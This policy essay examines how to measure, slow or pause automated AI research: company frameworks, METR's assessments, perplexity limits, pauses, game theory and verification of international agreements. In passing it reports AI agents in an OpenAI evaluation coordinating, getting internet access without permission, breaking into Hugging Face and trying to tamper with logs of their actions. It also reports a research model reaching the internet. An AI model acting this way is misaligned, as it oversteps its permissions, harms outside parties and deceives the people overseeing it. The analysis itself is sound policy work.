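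The result also depends on what the pace is compared with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI, whereas the threshold uses the past pace. By METR's rough estimates, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. Its pace is 1.9 times that of the past, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Someone who wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer to use the 1.6 figure.

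### Who gets access

All of this depends on data from inside the companies. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Including the company's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

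METR has worked with the same company under very different terms. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review the following month. The table compares these with the work METR published in November.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do |
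|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither |
| Automated research, November | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact anything not already public |

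In November, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a useful protection, because readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

Salvaggio objects that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, and that the report appeared shortly before a share offering that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, but it needs companies to give it access again. A coming share offering could also bias a company toward overstating its progress, which may appeal to investors, or understating it, because crossing a threshold may bring restrictions. Both problems are reasons not to make access depend on a company's goodwill.

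Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider embedding auditors or supervisors in certain AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and a federal office supervises national banks. Embedded evaluators would notice a change within days or weeks and could question staff soon afterward. But they might grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside. Public funding would at least keep their income from depending on the company's approval.

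Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent bodies could evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally. This is sensible because internal use can cause harm long before a release, if there is one. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate tests of hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. But this happened during an evaluation, so testing a system before internal use is safe only if the test is securely isolated.

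### Gaps in the rules on internal use

Most rules for AI companies apply when a model reaches customers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treat systems that a company uses only internally. They found gaps in all four as of January 2026.

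The rules often leave unclear which internal systems they cover. The EU's act seems to cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested the exact boundaries. The California and New York laws require large developers to review risks before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

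The rules are also written for products that change little between reviews. An internal system can change every day as staff train it further, connect it to new tools or let it direct other agents. An experiment may gradually become a system that the company relies on, with no clear date for the change. The EU's rules call for a new assessment when a model changes materially, but the company judges what is material. It could judge each of fifty 1% improvements immaterial, although together they make the system 64% better.

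Finally, regulators see too little of how companies use AI internally. California and New York require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. In the EU, companies must file detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for systems used only internally, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. This already matters because The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which it has no plans to release.

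Officials could demand more under some of these rules, but they must know what to ask for. The federal bill would let them request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that used a powerful model in secret would give them no reason to ask. New York requires large developers to register, so officials know whom to ask but not which systems exist. California protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the New York law.

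Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind after Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. For example, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it ran 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this lapse, but another company might have kept quiet.

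### Trade secrets, cost and false alarms

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic fears that the details it removed from METR's assessment would speed up its rivals. If it is right, publishing everything could worsen the problem that the measurements are supposed to reveal.

In March, Chan and colleagues rated staff surveys as low in sensitivity, the share of spending on computing as moderate, and a detailed breakdown of compute use as high. They suggest that companies report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets well but give poor warning of a jump at one company. If one of five equal companies tripled its pace and the others did not change, the industry total would rise to only 1.4 times its old level. It would be better for a few officials or auditors to see each company's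 figures and for the public to see the totals. Mowshowitz supports another option, a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

Confidential figures can still be wrong. A company that fears government intervention may understate how much it has automated, and companies may define tasks differently. Auditors could run the staff surveys themselves, using the same questions at every company, and check reported spending against accounts and computer logs.

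The cost of these measures varies. Companies already track their spending, staff numbers and compute, so reporting these would mostly mean agreeing on categories. Trials with human researchers and detailed reviews of errors in AI-written work cost much more. Software that records how researchers spend their time would also intrude on their privacy. But METR's assessment of Anthropic took only about 27 person-weeks, which is very little for a company of that size. Such work would be a heavier burden for small developers, and Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest requirements for companies at the frontier or above some threshold of ability in AI research.

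False alarms are harder to avoid, because adding indicators produces more of them. Suppose a government watches ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter. The chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 40%. If the government acts only when at least two indicators raise an alarm in the same quarter, the chance of acting on false alarms falls to about 9%. Real indicators are not independent, since one flawed test can affect several of them, so the true improvement would be smaller. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response when the first is real.

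A government can reduce this conflict by keeping its first response small. One unusual reading could lead to weekly reports and a visit from an evaluator, with more burdensome measures reserved for when several readings point the same way. Closer measurement would then start early, and a false alarm would waste only some staff time.

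## Commitments by developers to slow or stop

Developers are usually the first who can act on an early warning, because they know about a new system before outsiders do and can stop a training run without waiting for a law. However, they also have the most to gain from continuing development.

A company that commits in advance to slow or stop makes that decision before the pressure to continue is greatest. The pressure peaks when the company reaches its threshold, for example by finding that its newest model could double the pace of its research. The model may then be the most valuable thing the company owns, rivals may be only weeks behind, and the evidence of danger will probably be uncertain enough for reasonable people to disagree about it. A year earlier, the company did not know whether it or a rival would get there first, so a promise to stop would have seemed to require little sacrifice.

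### What a commitment needs

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that customers cannot easily get that help from the model.

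People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a promise, because someone who thinks no model will have the capability for twenty years expects to give up nothing until then.

A company's promise to slow or stop constrains it only if four requirements are met. The condition that triggers the promise has to be measurable, since people under pressure will read a vague one in their own favour. The company has to state what it will do, such as stop training or keep a model away from research. Someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, preferably someone who would not lose money by saying it has. Breaking the promise also has to cost the company something. If a two-month lead is worth $10 billion to a company, and breaking its promise would cost $1 billion in lost customers and staff, the promise will hold only if the company's leaders value it for other reasons.

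A drawback of deciding early is that the company knows less, and a promise nobody can change would preserve its early mistakes. But if the company can rewrite the promise at any time, it is hardly bound. One compromise would be to let the company propose changes that an outside body must approve.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that covers automated AI research. The table shows the first three parts of each company's commitment. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough.

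| | Anthropic (conditions of July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Capability gains at twice the fastest earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI has pushed progress well above historical rates, or can replace any Google team that improves algorithms at similar cost |
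| Action | Publish an assessment of the risk | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighten security, and require a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Judge | The company, with some outside review | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

OpenAI's rule for this "Critical" level is the clearest about what the developer must do, but one of the two conditions that can trigger it is met only after progress has already sped up. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for four months before OpenAI declared this condition met, its models would already have gained 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner but is harder to measure.

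Anthropic has weakened its commitment. In its first policy, published in 2023, it said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, which make it more open by giving outsiders such as METR something to check but do not slow development.

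The other two companies have also qualified their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

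None of the three companies set itself a penalty for breaking its framework, but California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. That is tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI. A company can also avoid the fine by rewriting its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore does more to discourage companies from secretly breaking their frameworks than from openly weakening them.

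### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It said it was pausing because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the pause would last two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

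The August pause partly resembled an if-then commitment, because evidence about a threshold set in advance helped cause it. But OpenAI itself decided what to stop and for how long.

The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Three days before work resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

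Frontier training then resumed without live internet access. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

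The automatic stop is a pure commitment because nobody has to argue for it at the time. The 35-second system removes nearly all of the delay between a decision and its effect. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would produce about 3,500 more in 35 seconds, enough for some harmful commands but not for a long project. Neither system shortens the time people take to notice a problem that the monitors miss, or to agree that a subtle problem justifies an order.

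The pauses show that a leading developer can stop and restart. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop because its research had become too fast, because a model that doubles the pace of research looks like a success, whereas one that escapes onto the internet is an obvious failure. An 11-day stop is also short. If staff kept developing better training methods during it, the pause delayed later models by less than 11 days.

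### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so several recent proposals would apply to all the leading developers. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which companies and governments would need before they could credibly promise to do it.

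In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies had to limit the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
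- Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI.
- The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI does. This would provide an outside judge, as long as the evaluators can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

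*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and accept embedded evaluators. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company. A defined administrative process would limit arbitrary decisions. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and include measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

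This plan comes closer than the company frameworks to having all four parts, and it keeps companies' existing liability for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's argument that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Lawsuits usually follow harm, however, so they are a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that a company believes it will avoid.

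### A wait before a new model does research

The speed limit is the part of Amodei's plan that deals most directly with recursive self-improvement. A developer that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

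Under such a rule, no one would have to decide when ordinary AI assistance becomes self-improvement in the strict sense. During the wait, staff could still use older models for research, the company could presumably sell the new one, and evaluators could study it before it influenced its successor.

The wait also has more effect when progress is faster. Suppose models improve continuously and research always uses the newest model that has completed its wait. The table shows how many times more efficient the newest model would be than the one doing the research.

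| Length of wait | Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | Efficiency doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 8 |

At the slower pace, which is close to recent estimates, even the longest wait keeps research models only moderately behind the newest ones. If progress became four or five times as fast, the same wait would keep them far behind. A wait therefore mainly slows an acceleration that has already begun, which is useful when nobody can predict its start.

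Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each of Amodei's measures would gain. The estimates are medians from very wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
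|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay is longer for the second milestone because progress has sped up by then, which is consistent with the previous table. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how "significantly greater" is interpreted. A company could update its research model every week and argue that each update was too small to count. To prevent this, the agency could compare each new version with the last one that completed the full delay.

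*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each model that "advances the frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. The commitment specifies an action and a measurable period, but Anthropic decides which models count and can end the experiment whenever it wants.

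Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend). No security incident caused the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

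Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from a better model while its researchers keep finding improvements that they can build into the later training run. A pause can therefore be expensive for a company without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

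Lifland would prefer to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, and the limit would also slow the search for better algorithms. He would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so a delay of a few months will not reduce the risk to the "very small" level that Amodei thinks careful developers can reach. Estimates of the delay can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how hard the safety problem is.

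### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting the capability of models instead of how soon companies may use them. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its loss is

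loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e*^loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures. OpenAI measures its models' loss, also called log-perplexity, on its internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while the company's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). The other columns are calculated from the formula.

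| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Newest models | Just under 0.8 | 2.2 | 45% |
| Level where Pachocki expects major new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and expects today's methods of checking models to work less well at that level. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read models' written reasoning.

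As algorithms improve, a company can train ever stronger models without exceeding a limit on training compute. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem because it applies to the resulting model, whether people or AI systems found the better algorithms. A METR employee makes a similar point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

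On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

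Companies would also need a fair way to compare their scores. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.53, so the second appears far closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. The companies would still need a shared set of test passages, since OpenAI cannot easily hand its private code to competitors.

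### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the effort to agree on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal score of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5. The best score on Epoch AI's similar public index has risen by about 14 points a year, so if the scales are comparable, the measure missed roughly a year's progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149,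 so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

OpenAI's own history supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Loss has fallen again since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

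Kaplan also warns that companies could make their scores look worse with almost no downside. A limit would give them a reason to do this, although developers normally want good scores. For example, a company could leave some source code out of pretraining and teach the model to program after the test. The model would then predict code poorly when tested but still learn to write it well.

His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

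These objections are convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. Kaplan proposes three: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what a limit on self-improvement should control, but METR's work at Anthropic showed that it is also very uncertain. Perplexity is easier to measure and companies know it earlier, so it could prompt closer tests, while the decision to stop would depend on the finished model.

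### Who gains from slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control. Large companies may benefit from rules that seem to burden them, because they can afford tests, auditors and lawyers whose cost might ruin a small competitor.

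Amodei had acknowledged in September that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking protection from competition when it supports regulation. But he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm. A company seeking protection would not normally request either. The waiting period would also most hold back whichever company had the strongest model. The accusation is more plausible for his proposals on testing and evaluators, because the costs weigh more heavily on smaller frontier developers. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the larger developers' advantage.

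Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown, and a company in the lead may well prefer a slower race. Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In his November plan, Amodei proposes giving the decisive powers to government. That meets the objection to the plan itself, but until a law passes, Anthropic still decides when to wait and for how long.

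Another objection is that a careful company helps its rivals. A company with a two-month lead may lose it if it alone waits 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research. OpenAI reported that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman respond that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. Amodei responds that competition can spread good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks the strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

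Common rules within the United States would not bind Chinese developers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the US has other ways to slow China, including tighter chip controls. That argument is plausible for a delay of a few months. Lifland thinks the necessary slowdown is far longer than the lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable.

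Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei takes this delay seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a four-month delay would lead to about 330,000 more deaths. He argues that progress will still seem fast, and that building AI too quickly is reckless. A waiting period would also sacrifice fewer benefits than a pause, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models.

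As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A four-month delay would lose about a third of one percent of those benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about a third of a percentage point. That is a small reduction for anyone who thinks the risk is several percent and that safety research can lower it in the time available. Someone who puts the total risk below a third of a percent should reject the delay on these assumptions, because even eliminating the risk would not justify it.

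## Agreements between countries to limit or pause self-improvement

A law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the same is true in reverse. A country that pauses alone may fall behind and still suffer if its rival loses control of an AI system. Each government therefore has to consider what the other would do before restricting its own developers.

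### When waiting is stable

Conitzer studies this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Two players, here countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *d* to both players. For example, if starting has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would harm a country by 30 times the benefit it hopes to gain, *d* is 1.5. The table shows the result for one country.

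| | Rival starts, dangers add up | Rival starts, dangers overlap completely | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country starts | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* | 1 − *d* |
| Country waits | −*d* | −*d* | 0 |

Two self-improvement processes might be twice as dangerous as one. But a second process would add no danger if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

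In every version, mutual waiting is stable only if both countries believe that *d* is above 1. Otherwise, a country whose rival is waiting would gain by starting.

If the dangers add up and *d* is between 0.5 and 1, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. At *d* = 0.75, for example, each loses 0.5 if both start. If *d* is below 0.5, both gain from starting and neither wants an agreement.

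When *d* is above 1 and one country starts anyway, the other's response depends on how much the dangers from their two processes overlap. If the dangers add up, the other country still waits, because starting would hurt it more than it helped. If they overlap completely, it starts too, because doing so adds no danger. If the second process adds half as much danger as the first, the other country gains 1 − *d*/2 by starting, so it waits only if *d* is above 2.

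Conitzer compares complete overlap to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Each likes candles but would never light one if they lived there alone. Once one tenant lights a candle, though, a second candle won't change whether the house burns down, so the other may as well enjoy one too. Conitzer suggests that the tenants could end up in this absurd position out of habit, having always lit smaller, safer candles. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead.

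These situations call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each country gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. The tenants both want to keep their agreement as long as each trusts the other to keep it, so inspections that build confidence might be enough.

In the model, a rival's success neither helps nor harms a country, apart from the danger. If one country's gain were entirely the other's loss, as it might be with military power, the dilemma would arise over a wider range of *d*. Racing would leave both countries worse off at any *d* above zero, yet both would still start whenever *d* was below 1.

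Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of the leader's advantage to a similar game. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In Conitzer's terms, a 15% risk makes *d* equal to 1 if the catastrophe would be about 6.7 times as bad as success would be good. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners could decide who wins. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

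Their model also includes a case where the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. Opponents of a pause fear this outcome most, and it can happen even when the leader is acting in its own interest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but choosing the 15% figure required judgement because it comes from surveys with widely varying answers.

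### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also need rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

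The rule for when limits begin could be based on a measured speed-up of AI research, but two rival governments could interpret an estimate as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic very differently. They might find it easier to agree on a rule about what AI systems are allowed to do, such as whether they may train their own successors without human approval.

A rule for ending the pause matters just as much. Without one, a country that thought the danger had passed could get out only by breaking the agreement. If the rule required every member's consent, any country that was behind could prolong the pause while it caught up in other ways.

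Anthropic notes that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. Its offer to pause requires little of it for now, because the systems needed to verify a pause do not exist. Whether it keeps its promise to help build them will be a better test of how serious the offer is.

### How inspectors could check

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a difficult agreement that countries managed to verify, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build. It considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. Unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Satellites can help find a large data centre, but they cannot show what it is computing. Countries would also have a strong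 incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued could inherit the lead.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and they have to rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification.

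| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip has done | The other side may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors need trusted computers to rerun parts of the work |
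| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | It is hard to prove the findings to other countries |

Sensors can help inspectors check whether a data centre has declared all its computing. If power readings suggest that it did 100 units of computing, but its declared jobs needed only 70, inspectors know to ask about the other 30. They can also rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that those are genuine.

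Only the last three layers are close to ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and intelligence agencies already monitor rival countries. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified, but they expect that countries could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a country determined to cheat.

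Several imperfect ways of detecting violations can be useful together. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation within a year, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would expose it. The real figure would be lower, because a project with few participants and tight security would be harder for all three to detect.

These methods cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which includes today's frontier training. Better algorithms would gradually make the methods less effective. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a forbidden training run that needs 9,000 chips now would need 1,000 in two years. An agreement that limited large training runs but did not limit research on algorithms would become harder to enforce each year.

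A limit on self-improvement is also harder to check than a limit on training. Agents that do AI research use the same chips as agents that write software for customers, and inspectors probably could not tell them apart by measuring power use. They would have to learn what the agents were working on from the chips' records, the traffic between chips or the people who direct the work. Amodei has proposed a waiting period in the United States before new models may do research. An agreement between countries to impose such a wait would be hard to check for the same reason.

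An inspector could steal model weights, and a government that expects to lose its secrets would probably refuse to sign an agreement. A country could also abuse the power to shut down a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues recommend inspection methods that reveal only whether a country is complying, and say that more than one party should have to approve any enforcement action.

### The threat of sabotage

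Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that countries will pause voluntarily, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect countries to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

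The threats escalate. A country would start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs to weaken the resulting model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

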